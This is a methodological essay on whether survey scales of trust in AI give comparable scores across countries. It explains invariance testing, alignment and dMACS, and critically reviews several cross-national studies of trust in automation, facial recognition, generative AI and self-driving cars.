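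| Items 3 and 4 | −0.4 / 0.8 = −0.5 | Intercepts of items 1 and 2 are 0.8 higher in B |

Clerks in B trust the system half a unit more than clerks in A according to the first analysis, but half a unit less according to the second. Both models have the same number of parameters and reproduce the four averages perfectly, so their chi-square, CFI and RMSEA are identical, and researchers can't use fit statistics to choose between them.

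An automatic search would still choose an answer, but the choice would depend on sampling error. With all four intercepts held equal across groups, the estimated gap is zero and every item is off by 0.4. Sampling error will make one item look slightly worse than the rest. If that is item 1, the analyst frees it, and the other three items pull the estimated gap below zero. Item 2 now fits worst, so the analyst frees it too, which gives a gap of −0.5. If item 3 had looked slightly worse at the start, the same procedure would have given a gap of +0.5.

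Choosing the right anchors requires knowledge of the items. Items 3 and 4 are poor anchors if the law in B obliges clerks to check the system's work, and items 1 and 2 are poor anchors if the translator used milder words for "reliable" and "accurate". Researchers should name their anchors and give their reasons before they see the gap, then report the results with other defensible anchors.

With three or more countries, the anchors may also differ between pairs of countries. If item 4 is faulty only in B and item 3 only in C, the comparison of A with B depends on items 1, 2 and 3, and the comparison of A with C depends on items 1, 2 and 4. A single ranking of the three countries would mix two slightly different definitions of trust.

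### Alignment for many countries

Nobody can choose anchors by hand for dozens of countries. Asparouhov and Muthén proposed an automatic method, called alignment, in 2014. It has four steps:

1. Fit the configural model, with average trust set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in every country. Each country gets its own loadings and intercepts.
2. Give each country a trial average *α* and standard deviation *ψ*. These change its loadings and intercepts in a fixed way, without affecting the fit:

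   new loading = old loading / *ψ*

   new intercept = old intercept − *α* × old loading / *ψ*

3. For every item and every pair of countries, take the difference between the two loadings and between the two intercepts. Turn each difference into a penalty and add up the penalties, giving more weight to larger samples. Keep the averages and standard deviations that make the total smallest.
4. Count the loadings and intercepts that still differ.

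With 68 countries, there are 2,278 pairs, so even a three-item factor involves 13,668 differences. The aligned model fits exactly as well as the configural one, so good fit is no evidence that the aligned averages are right.

The result depends on the penalty in step 3. In the original method, the penalty for each difference is roughly its square root. One difference of 0.8 therefore adds about 0.9, while eight differences of 0.1 add about 2.5 in total, so the method favors solutions with a few large differences over those with many small ones. It assumes that most items work alike in most countries.

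In the four-item example, gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 have equal penalties (2 × √0.8 = 1.79), so alignment can't distinguish them either. If item 3 also averages 0.4 higher in B, a gap of +0.5 leaves one item out of line, for a penalty of 0.89, while a gap of −0.5 leaves three out of line, for a penalty of 2.68. Alignment therefore gives +0.5. If the penalty were the squared difference, alignment would average the four item differences and give a gap of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Neither estimate is reliable if the translator softened three items and got only the fourth right.

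Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that countries are usually comparable if no more than 20 percent of the parameters differ. According to Bratt, they later suggested that higher shares can be acceptable. Other researchers use 25 percent. The share depends partly on sample size, because the software Bratt used counts a parameter as different if the difference is statistically significant, which happens more easily in large samples. It also depends on the model. When Bratt analysed the two sets of questions separately across countries, the share was always below 20 percent for trust in other people and between 20 and 41 percent for political trust. With both sets in one model, it was never below about 30 percent.

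### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

Yang and Ma's reanalysis of a global survey of trust in scientists is a good test of these methods. The survey's 12 items measure competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, with three items for each. The original study ranked countries by the average of all 12. Because scalar invariance had failed (the CFI fell by .029), Yang and Ma tried partial invariance, but the software could not find a solution.

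So the researchers aligned each of the four factors separately. They accepted a factor only if fewer than 20 percent of its parameters differed between countries and R² exceeded 0.90. R² measures how much differences in the factor's average and spread can explain the variation in loadings or intercepts between countries.

| Factor | Intercepts that differed | R² for intercepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
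| Competence | 9.8% | Far below zero | Rejected |
| Integrity | 11.3% | Far below zero | Rejected |
| Benevolence | 9.8% | 0.999 | Accepted |
| Openness | 7.4% | 0.999 | Accepted |

All four factors comfortably met the 20 percent rule, so competence and integrity failed only on R². Yang and Ma suggest that the failure may reflect limited comparability between countries, but it seems at least as likely that the calculation broke down. The R² values for the two factors were below minus 100 million, which makes no sense for a share of variation, and their common loadings were zero even though their average loadings were around 0.6.

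Albania alone may have caused the trouble with competence. With survey weights, the four-factor model fitted very badly there (a CFI of 0.591), and all three competence loadings stood out from those in other countries. Competence aligned well when Yang and Ma either left out the weights or first removed the countries where the model fitted badly. The case against integrity is stronger because it failed in all six versions of the analysis.

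Yang and Ma averaged benevolence and openness into a new score, and 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed rank. They had made two changes at once, so the new ranks may not be due to correcting for non-invariance. They also ranked countries by the plain average of the same six items, which separates the effects of the two changes.

| Scores compared | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
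|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 items, and six aligned items | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| All 12 items, and the same six items unaligned | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Six items unaligned, and the same six aligned | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |

Most of the changes in the country ranking came from dropping half the questionnaire. Alignment itself typically moved a country by one place or not at all. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science also trusted scientists less, but this association was no longer significant with the aligned score. Its size did not differ significantly between the aligned and unaligned six-item scores, so this change also came from dropping items.

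For some countries, survey weights affected the ranking more than alignment did. Ethiopia ranked 66th and Uruguay 56th on weighted averages of the aligned scores, but 37th and 38th on unweighted averages. Egypt and India took the top two places either way. Readers can rely on the broad order (the old and new rankings correlated at 0.97) but should not make much of the difference between 30th and 40th place. They should be as cautious with global rankings of trust in AI, few of which include an analysis that would let readers check them.

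### Many small differences, and how much they matter

If nearly every item differs slightly in nearly every country, there are no true anchors, and the invariant majority that alignment depends on may not exist. *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (Van De Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) builds on work by Muthén and Asparouhov to introduce a Bayesian alternative called approximate invariance. The analyst states in advance that differences in loadings and intercepts are probably small. For example, a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 means that 95 percent of differences are expected to lie within about 0.2 of zero.

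The drawback, as *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains, is that the model also pulls large differences towards zero. Suppose the data alone put an intercept 0.8 higher in B, with a standard error of 0.1. If average trust is held constant, the model gives this evidence and the prior expectation of zero equal weight, so the estimate is 0.4. The method therefore works well when there are many small differences and badly when there is a single gross mistranslation. The reverse is true of alignment. Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019) ran simulations to find out when each approach gives valid comparisons. A researcher with four items has little hope of learning from the data whether the differences are many and small or few and large.

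It is often more useful to ask how much the non-invariance matters. A common effect size, dMACS, measures how far apart the expected answers of equally trusting people in two countries are. If the intercepts differ by Δ*τ* and the loadings by Δ*λ*, and trust has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

dMACS = √(Δ*τ*² + Δ*λ*²) / standard deviation of the answers

If an item's intercept is 0.4 higher in one country, its loadings are equal and its standard deviation is 1, its dMACS is 0.4. On a scale that takes the unweighted average of four items, one such item raises that country's score by 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. That could explain all of a reported gap of 0.1 between countries, but only a quarter of a gap of 0.4.

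The same reasoning supports part of Talik and colleagues' comparison. Their scale failed the test for scalar invariance, but the item about future use accounts for less than a third of the American lead over Poland, so most of the lead remains if the other three items work the same way in both countries.

### The case against requiring invariance

Some methodologists go further and deny that invariance is necessary. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of rating scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of the answers cannot exceed (5 − *m*) × (*m* − 1), where *m* is the average. At an average of 3 the limit is 4, but at an average of 4.8 it is only 0.76. If almost everyone in a country agrees with every item, the answers vary too little to covary much, and the loadings shrink. A scale could therefore fail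 the test simply because people in one country trust AI a great deal, even if people everywhere understand every word alike.

Welzel and colleagues also maintain that non-invariance does not harm a scale's relations with other variables. According to Bratt, they make a related argument that most errors in individual answers are random and largely cancel out in a national average from a sample of a thousand. This is a good argument about errors caused by carelessness or a passing bad mood, but it does not cover a mistranslated word, which pushes every answer in the country in the same direction.

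Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to the logic of the requirement. A failed test shows that the gap between two countries varies from item to item, but the gap still has an average, just as a drug that helps some patients more than others still has an average effect. If a difference in one item belongs to what the researcher wants to measure, removing the item makes the measure worse. Every repair also assumes something about the pattern of differences that a short scale can't test, as the four-item example illustrates. Robitzsch and Lüdtke do want evidence that items mean the same thing, but, in words that Bratt quotes, testing "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence".

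Funder and Gardiner worry that requiring invariance harms science. Bratt quotes them calling the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". A psychologist who collects data in 20 countries may fail a cross-country invariance test and struggle to publish, while a colleague who surveys students on one campus never has to pass one. Strict standards could therefore leave the field with less evidence about people outside a few universities. Funder and Gardiner also point out that factor scores have a different scale in each data set, whereas anyone can compare a plain average of 3.4 with last year's.

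In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost trace the invariance requirement to psychometricians who developed the tests so that employers and schools could select individuals fairly. For that purpose, any influence of culture on a score is a nuisance, but researchers who compare cultures want to study that influence. They examine a scale of how fair people consider their society, using data from 30 countries. The scale failed the invariance test badly, with 52 percent of parameters differing after alignment. Yet the plain national averages correlated 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government, and they did better than the aligned scores on two of three outside measures.

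### The replies

In reply to the arithmetic argument, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that answers clustered at the end of the scale need not distort the loadings if the model treats them as ordered categories. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because if 98 percent of people in a country tick "strongly agree", no model can estimate well how their answers vary together.

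Their other objection is that correlations with outside measures can't establish that national averages are comparable, because interpreting those correlations already assumes comparability. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues also warn that a biased scale can still produce the expected correlations. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defended their position in *Against the Mainstream*, offering a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales generate non-invariance. Such a proof shows that non-invariance can arise without any difference in meaning, but not that it did so for a particular item.

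Sterner and Goretzko tested the point about correlations in *The mismeasure of comparability* (2026), with simulated data that resembled Kusano and colleagues' study. Shifted thresholds or intercepts could weaken a correlation between countries, inflate it or suppress it, depending on how the bias related to the construct. A small calculation shows why. Let true trust have a standard deviation of 1 across countries and correlate 0.5 with some outside index, such as the quality of government. Let item bias have a standard deviation of 0.5 and be unrelated to trust. The national averages contain both, so

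observed correlation = (0.5 + 0.5 × correlation of bias with index) / √(1 + 0.25)

| Correlation of the bias with the index | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| +0.5 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.22 |

The second row is troubling because the scale looks better than a perfect measure of trust, which would correlate with the index at only 0.5. The scale does so because its errors also correlate with the index. If people in well-governed countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements, a researcher would mistake that habit for evidence that the scale is valid.

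Correlations across countries are also imprecise. With 30 countries, an observed correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.79, so small differences between correlations are a poor guide to which score is better.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from two ideas of what a score is. In a reflective model, an underlying attitude causes the answers, and the items are interchangeable signs of it. In a formative model, the items define the score. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a survey can add up glasses of beer, wine and spirits even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. No hidden variable has to cause all three answers, so there are no loadings that need to be equal.

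Welzel and colleagues treat their scales of values as formative, and Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for doing so. Whether such treatment is justified could differ between questionnaires about AI. An index of the uses of AI that people would accept, such as medical diagnosis, policing and hiring, is plausibly formative, since someone can welcome AI in diagnosis and reject it in policing. It is much harder to see the Jian scale as formative, because items such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable" are nearly synonyms and belong together only because they reflect the same attitude.

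A formative score does not require a common factor, but its items must still be comparable. If an index of drinking counts glasses of wine, a glass has to hold the same amount in both countries. Similarly, a question about AI in policing has to make respondents in both countries think of similar technology. Translation and interviewing therefore remain as important as ever. The choice of items is also decisive, because adding a question about policing changes what the index means.

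The two sides also disagree about whether correlations with outside indicators support comparisons of national averages. Such correlations can make it implausible that a scale measures nothing of interest. They are much weaker evidence for any one country's position, since 30 countries can follow an index closely overall while one of them is far out of place. India was such a case in Kusano and colleagues' data, with high ratings of the fairness of society but low scores on the outside indicators. The correlations don't show whether Indians really consider their society that fair or whether the scale works differently there.

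The choice between plain national averages and aligned scores sometimes matters very little. In Bratt's data, the two correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, but in Kusano and colleagues' data the correlation was only 0.44. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to calculate both. Bratt also found that plain averages understate uncertainty. In the latest round, the overlap between countries' confidence intervals for trust in other people was 4.9 percent with plain averages and 8.4 percent with aligned scores, so plain averages make more countries look clearly different.

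Bratt, who favours plain averages for simple description, also shows that a scale can have measurement invariance without giving comparable answers. His evidence comes from one survey round during the pandemic, in which nine of the 31 countries switched from interviews to questionnaires that people filled in themselves, which probably made their answers more candid.

Each position makes its own demands on a scale of trust in AI.

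| Position | What researchers would have to provide before ranking countries |
|---|---|
| Invariance is necessary | Equal loadings and thresholds, or anchors with stated reasons, in a model suited to ordered answers |
| The items define the score | A list of items and weights fixed in advance, with evidence that each item and answer option has the same meaning in each language |
| Outside measures can vouch for the score | Predictions, made in advance, of how national averages relate to other national figures, with data from dozens of countries |

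The last demand is the hardest to meet in studies of trust in AI. Theory gives few firm predictions about which countries should trust AI most. The obvious outside measure is how many people use AI, but use also depends on price, on whether employers require it and on how well the products work in the local language.

A researcher with clerks in only two countries can't use outside correlations, because two points always lie on a straight line and the correlation is always 1 or −1. If trust is an attitude that causes the clerks' answers, she has to defend her anchors with evidence from translators and interviews. She should then calculate the gap between the countries under every defensible choice of anchors, and rank them only if the sign of the gap never changes.

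## What tests across countries have found

Few researchers have tested whether a scale of trust in AI or automation works the same way in different countries. Their tests usually found equal or nearly equal loadings. They found equal intercepts, which are needed to rank countries by average trust, much less often. Only one study appears to report equal intercepts for every item of a trust scale, and it had 157 participants in three countries.

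### Smartphones and drones in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Chien (2016) developed the Cultural Trust Instrument, an 18-item questionnaire for comparing countries, in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*. Nine items measure general trust in automation by asking about smartphones, and the other nine measure trust in a specific system. Chien gave it to 120 students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students answered the general items first, then controlled simulated drones with automated aids that marked possible targets or helped prevent collisions, and finally rated those aids on the specific items.

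In each half, one item did not load equally across the three countries. Holding the general items' loadings equal raised the chi-square by 23.5 on 12 degrees of freedom (p = .024) and lowered the CFI by .010. Chien traced this to an item about whether a smartphone makes the respondent more likely to perform better, which loaded 0.89 in the United States and 0.79 in Turkey but 0.65 in Taiwan. The loadings of the other eight general items could be treated as equal.

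In the specific half, the chi-square rose by 24.0 on 12 degrees of freedom (p = .020), though the CFI fell by only .002. The suspect item states that the system "uses appropriate methods to reach decisions". Larasati and colleagues' interviewees had also disagreed about what "appropriate methods" means. After freeing the item's loading, Chien counted the remaining items as passing, although the remaining difference (18.309 on 10 degrees of freedom) was just above the usual cutoff of 18.307.

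Chien's invariance test of the specific half also treated the 420 ratings per country as if they came from 420 separate people, when the same 120 students gave all of them. Each student rated the target aid after both of two sessions (240 ratings), and 90 of them also rated the collision aid twice (180 ratings). Repeated ratings by one person carry less information than ratings by different people, so the chi-square is too high. If the 420 ratings were worth fewer than about 370 independent ones, the difference in loadings would no longer be significant.

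Chien did not test the intercepts at all. The tests stop at the loadings and at the weights that link the subscales to overall trust. Chien still concludes that researchers can compare both summed scores and factor scores between countries, and reports these averages on a five-point scale:

| Items | USA | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: performance (a smartphone makes me more effective) | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
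| General: process (its information is good and sufficient) | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| General: context (it helps under pressure) | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| **General trust overall** | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Specific: performance | 3.90 | 3.85 | 3.63 |
| Specific: process | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| Specific: purpose (I am confident in it and can rely on it) | 3.17 | 3.44 | 3.18 |

Each of the three general subscales ranks the countries in a different order. About three quarters of the gap in general trust between Americans and Turks comes from the process items, and almost none comes from the performance items. If all three subscales measured one attitude toward automation, lower trust in Turkey should have lowered all three scores. This is the same pattern as unequal intercepts, but across subscales instead of single items.

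The translation may have contributed. The English and Chinese versions ask about smartphones, but the Turkish version asks about a *cep telefonu*, which can be any mobile phone. A basic phone can make someone more effective at work while providing little information, so this wording could lower the process scores without affecting the performance scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because the process items also show the largest gap between Americans and Turks in the specific half, where the students rated drone aids.

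The purpose items come closest of the 18 to most researchers' definition of trust, since they cover confidence in a system and willingness to depend on it. Americans averaged 3.17 on these items and Turks averaged 3.18. So the conclusion that Turks trust automation less depends heavily on counting opinions about information and ease of use as trust.

### Composite scores and the MICOM procedure

*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas, 2025) tested another questionnaire, the HCTS, with 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. Participants watched a two-minute video about police use of facial recognition in China and London, and imagined such a system in their own country. They then rated its competence, benevolence and risks, and the legal and technical protections around it. Three more items measured trust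 itself.

Beltrão and colleagues worked with composites instead of factors. A composite is a weighted sum of items, with weights that the software estimates from the data. The matching test, called MICOM (measurement invariance of composite models), therefore compares weights. It has three steps:

1. **Configural invariance.** Check that every country had the same items, the same treatment of data and the same software settings. This is a check of the study's design and involves no statistical test.
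2. **Compositional invariance.** Estimate the weights in country A and in country B, apply both sets to the same answers, and correlate the two resulting scores. Identical weights give a correlation of 1. Then shuffle the country labels many times (1,000 in this study) and recalculate the correlation each time. The composite fails if the real correlation is among the lowest 5 percent of the shuffled ones.
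3. **Equal averages and variances.** Compare the composites' averages and variances. If these are equal too, the analyst can pool the countries' data.

The correlation in the second step stays close to 1 even when the weights differ a lot. If three items all correlate at 0.6, and their weights are in the ratio 1:1:1 in A and 3:2:1 in B, the two scores still correlate at 0.985. A small study can easily miss such a difference in weights, but the difference also does little harm.

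The second step also ignores intercepts, which is a more serious limitation. If a translation lowers every answer to an item by 0.4 in B, the correlations between items don't change, so the weights don't either, and the composite passes. The error then appears in the third step as a difference in averages, which researchers can't distinguish from a difference in trust. Passing the second step allows researchers to compare how composites relate to each other, but it is not enough for comparing average trust.

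Before starting, Beltrão and colleagues dropped two of the 11 items that measure the four perceptions. One was "I must be cautious when using facial recognition systems". It fitted well with the other items about risk in Estonia, but it fitted poorly in Malaysia and was unrelated to them in Mongolia. Like "wary" on the Jian scale, "cautious" can describe someone who trusts the system but is careful. The other dropped item was about whether the system has all the expected functions.

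Only three of the ten pairs of countries passed the second step on all five composites: Brazil with Singapore, Singapore with Estonia, and Malaysia with Mongolia. The article's discussion at one point mistakenly gives three as the number of pairs that failed, but its table of p-values shows seven. Brazil and Malaysia differed on three composites, Malaysia and Estonia on two, and the other five pairs on one each. Half of these ten differences were on the composite for trust itself. Its items cover willingness to use facial recognition, reliance on it for law enforcement and trust in its results, so opinions of the police may affect the law enforcement item more than the others.

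Seven of the ten country pairs failed at least one of their five tests. With a cutoff of .05 for each test, two countries with identical weights would still fail at least one of five independent tests 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Lowering the cutoff to .01 reduces that risk to 5 percent, and then only three pairs fail: Brazil with Malaysia, Malaysia with Estonia, and Estonia with Mongolia. Both counts are uncertain because there were only 107 to 133 people per country.

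Beltrão and colleagues then compared what predicts trust. Perceived benevolence was a stronger predictor than perceived competence in Brazil, Malaysia and Mongolia, and the reverse was true in Singapore and Estonia. They suggest that designers should emphasise different qualities in the two sets of countries, but there is too little evidence for this. Among the three pairs that passed, the only significant difference was in the coefficient for competence, which was 0.41 in Singapore and 0.15 in Brazil (p = .011).

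### Generative AI in China and the United States

In a larger study, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the 22-item Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS). It has four factors: affective trust ("AI is my close friend"), competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They chose the items using a survey of 1,546 people, then tested them in a second survey of 700 people in China and 726 in the United States.

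The factor structure and loadings held across the two countries, but the intercepts did not. Sun and colleagues reached only partial scalar invariance, by letting the intercepts of problem items differ. Of the tests on trust scales, this one had by far the best chance of detecting unequal intercepts, so it deserves the most weight. The fit figures and the list of problem items are in a supplement, so the article alone doesn't show how many items in each factor kept equal intercepts.

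Some of these items could plausibly mean different things in different countries. Several come from a 1982 scale of trust between people. One is the statement that, if the AI thought the respondent had handled a situation badly, "he/she would not criticize me in front of other people". An American might agree because a chatbot has no audience, while a Chinese respondent might think first of losing face, or the other way round. Interviews in both countries would help show how people interpret the item.

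Sun and colleagues then sorted respondents into six profiles by their scores on the four factors. The largest profile, 54 percent of the sample, combined high trust with low perceived risk, and Chinese respondents were more likely to belong to it. Unequal intercepts could produce part of this difference by moving people between profiles, and the analysis as described does not correct for them. The figures for the smaller profiles are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.49 and 5.11 and describe Americans as "less likely" to belong in both cases, although an odds ratio above 1 normally means more likely.

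The two samples differed in more than nationality. The Chinese respondents came from the online panel Credamo and the Americans from Prolific. In the second survey, the average age was 32 for the Chinese and 42 for the Americans, and women made up 68 percent of the Chinese sample and 52 percent of the American sample. The Chinese also rated generative AI as more important in their daily lives (5.8 against 4.9), and this rating correlated 0.59 with trust.

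The American figures also changed sharply between surveys, with Americans rating the importance of generative AI at only 2.9 in the first. Unless the question or its answer scale changed, the two American samples, both from the same platform, differed from each other twice as much as the American and Chinese samples did in the second survey. Results for the United States can evidently depend heavily on which Americans sign up.

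### Self-driving cars and a full pass

The study with equal intercepts, *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026), surveyed 50 Americans, 66 Germans and 41 Panamanians in 2022. It used two six-item scales. One measures trust in AI generally and in difficult situations, such as driving through construction zones. The other measures trust in a self-driving car to perform highway tasks such as braking and changing lanes.

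Tolbert and Nojoumian treated the answers as ordered categories, which suits five-point items. Both scales passed at every level. The CFI never changed by more than .001, so the scales would also meet the strict .002 limit that Meade and colleagues proposed.

However, passing the invariance test means little with so few people. Six items with five options each have six loadings and 24 thresholds, and 41 Panamanians are far too few to estimate them well. A rough calculation from the published fit figures suggests that Panamanians' answers to one item could have been off by nearly half a standard deviation without lowering the CFI by .010. The researchers had also kept only six of the 16 items they wrote about driving tasks, partly because those six fitted well, and then tested invariance on the same people. They acknowledge that the groups were too small and that they had no second sample.

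Panamanians clearly trusted the car less to handle highway tasks, averaging 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for Americans and 0.58 for Germans. One faulty item could not produce this difference. The gap between Americans and Panamanians is about 0.8 standard deviations, and even an item that is off by 0.5 standard deviations moves a six-item average by less than 0.1.

A fault shared by all the items could produce this gap, and the invariance test would not detect it. The answer options run from "distrust" to "trust", and the researchers translated them by machine before a native speaker reviewed them. If the Spanish word for "trust" is stronger than the English one, every Panamanian answer would be lower. But the scale of general trust in AI has the same options, and on that scale Panamanians scored only 0.10 below Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant.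 If the options affect both scales equally, they can explain at most about half of the larger gap.

The rest of the gap could be a cultural difference, or it could reflect Panama's roads or how people joined the survey. Panamanians joined through chains of acquaintances, while most Americans and Germans joined through an online recruitment platform. Adjusting for age, gender and education did not remove the gap.

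### Scales of neighbouring ideas

Researchers have reported equal intercepts for some questionnaires that measure something close to trust in AI. In the largest test, *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues used five items to measure how confident 13,796 people in 12 countries were that they could learn to use AI. Their scalar model has the right number of degrees of freedom, unlike the one for the AIAS-4.

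Their scale passed narrowly. Setting the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by .009 (the limit was .010) and left the RMSEA at .097 (they had relaxed the limit to .10). *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, also reports a CFI drop of .009 but calls the result "borderline". That result came from a model with separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses. With a single factor, the CFI fell by .015 and scalar invariance failed.

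The CFI is also fairly insensitive to misfit on this scale, as it was on the AIAS-4, because the five items, which all begin "I'm confident in my ability to", correlate so strongly. Setting the intercepts equal raised the chi-square minus its degrees of freedom by about 510 but lowered the CFI by only .009.

Oksanen and colleagues also tested the scale on five separate samples from Finland, all surveyed in Finnish, and studies of trust should make the same kind of comparison. Setting the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by .006 across these samples, compared with .009 across 12 countries and nine language versions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that differences between samples can cause much of the misfit that researchers attribute to differences between countries.

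Confidence in one's own ability may also be easier to compare across countries than trust in AI. Respondents rating their ability to learn have to think about themselves, but to rate their trust in AI they have to imagine a system, its owner and perhaps a regulator, all of which may differ between countries.

In *Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust*, Tan, Schoorman and colleagues (2025) tested five items about trust in other people on 2,786 working adults in 30 countries. They grouped the countries into six cultural clusters and found strong support for equal loadings. They reported equal intercepts only after regrouping nine of the countries as "tight" or "loose", according to how strictly a society enforces its norms. Grouping can hide item bias. If an intercept is 0.4 too high in one tight country and 0.4 too low in another with the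 same sample size, the errors cancel out and the tight group looks unbiased. The result does not support comparing any two of the nine countries.

### The results side by side

| Study | What it measured | Countries and people | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chien | Trust in automation | USA, Taiwan, Turkey; 120 each | All but one item in each half | Not tested |
| Beltrão and colleagues | Trust in facial recognition | Five countries; 107 to 133 each | Equal weights in three of ten pairs | Not part of the method |
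| Sun and colleagues | Trust in generative AI | China, 700; USA, 726 | Yes | Only for some items |
| Tolbert and Nojoumian | Trust in AI and self-driving cars | USA, 50; Germany, 66; Panama, 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Talik and colleagues | General attitude to AI | Poland, 511; UK, 230; USA, 300 | All but one item | No |
| *Beyond Killer Robots* | Support for military AI | Nine countries | Yes | No with one factor, borderline with two |
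| Oksanen and colleagues | Confidence in learning AI | 12 countries; 13,796 in all | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Tan and colleagues | Propensity to trust people | 30 countries; 2,786 in all | Yes, across six clusters | Only between two groups of countries |

The two clearest passes in the last column come from the smallest study and from the scale with the most repetitive items, so both tests had little chance of finding a problem. Among the tests of trust scales, the one with the most people per country found unequal intercepts. The evidence is thin, and it gives no good reason to assume that average scores on any of these trust scales are comparable between countries.

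There is better evidence that the loadings are equal across countries. Researchers can reasonably use HAITS to test whether trust in generative AI is more strongly related to its use in China than in the United States, provided that the two samples are alike in other ways. There is much less support for such comparisons with the HCTS.

Abstracts and conclusions tend to give a more favorable picture than the test results. Sun and colleagues conclude that their scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups", though the intercepts were only partly equal between countries. *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the Cultural Trust Instrument "reliably measured human trust in automation across cultures". This earlier paper on the instrument also had German participants. Tolbert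 and Nojoumian cite a trust scale by Chien's team as validated in four countries. Beltrão and colleagues are more careful and warn that comparisons between countries may mislead.

A good fit in pooled data can also be misleading. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, a survey of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, reports an excellent fit for one model of all the respondents together (CFI 0.995, RMSEA 0.014). Such a model can't reveal differences between countries, and pooling can even make a response bias look like part of trust. Suppose that people in one of two equally large samples habitually answer every item 0.4 points higher than people in the other. In the pooled data this adds 0.4² / 4 = 0.04 to the covariance between every pair of items, so the items seem slightly more closely related, and part of the "trust"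 factor is really a difference in habit.

Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in 12 countries. Researchers could test a trust scale with several items far more thoroughly in a survey of that size than in most of the studies above.

### Hofstede's dimensions as an explanation

Researchers often explain differences between countries using the scores that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede gave countries on several dimensions of culture. His original data came from IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. Studies of trust mostly use three of the dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, and uncertainty avoidance (how threatening people find ambiguity).

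The countries' scores on cultural dimensions did not explain the HCTS results well. The scale worked most similarly in Singapore and Estonia, but Singapore scores 74 on power distance and 8 on uncertainty avoidance, while Estonia scores 40 and 60. Beltrão and colleagues point out that Singapore and Estonia have the highest individualism scores of the five countries. They also suggest that Malaysia and Mongolia resemble each other because both score very high on power distance.

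They call these ideas speculative, and a short calculation shows why. Any two of the five countries have a 20 percent chance of taking either the top two or the bottom two places on a dimension. Across three unrelated dimensions, the chance that they do so at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. So about half of all pairs would have a cultural explanation available even if culture had nothing to do with the result.

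Chien measured the students' values directly, and the results contradicted Hofstede's scores. The American students had the highest uncertainty avoidance of the three groups, although Hofstede's scores put Americans lowest. The Turkish students had the lowest power distance, although his scores put Turks highest. Students in the 2010s may well differ from the IBM employees Hofstede surveyed in the 1970s. The values questionnaire may also have unequal intercepts, in which case neither ranking is reliable.

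The cultural values explained little of the variation in general trust. General trust correlated 0.18 with individualism, 0.13 with uncertainty avoidance and 0.05 with power distance, and none of these correlations was significant within Taiwan or Turkey. Americans scored about a quarter of a point higher than Turks on both individualism and uncertainty avoidance. If trust and values vary by similar amounts from person to person, these two differences would account for roughly 0.07 points of the 0.43-point gap in general trust.

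Uncertainty avoidance can also be used to explain opposite results. In Chien's data, Americans had the highest uncertainty avoidance and the highest general trust. Sun and colleagues found that American respondents were less trusting than Chinese respondents, and linked this to Americans' higher uncertainty avoidance. Perhaps uncertainty avoidance raises trust in familiar smartphones and lowers trust in chatbots, but neither study tested this.

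Researchers who compare only two or three countries can't separate the effect of a cultural dimension from the effects of income, regulation, the local quality of the technology or other differences between the countries. They would need either data from dozens of countries or evidence that differences in people's own values explain the gap between countries.

### When a country stands in for a culture

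All of these studies use countries as a substitute for cultures, which Beltrão and colleagues admit is superficial. Their 109 participants in Singapore could answer in English, Chinese, Tamil or Malay, so the Singaporean result may combine four versions of the questionnaire. Each of Chien's national samples came from a single university, but Chien required participants to have gone to school in the country they represented, which excluded most international students.

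The published HCTS data could help to separate the effects of language from those of country. Beltrão and colleagues offered a Chinese version in Singapore, Malaysia and Mongolia, and a Malay version in Singapore and Malaysia. If the data record which version each person chose, an analyst could check whether answers differ more between language versions within one country or between countries using the same version. The groups would be small, but a larger study could use the same design.

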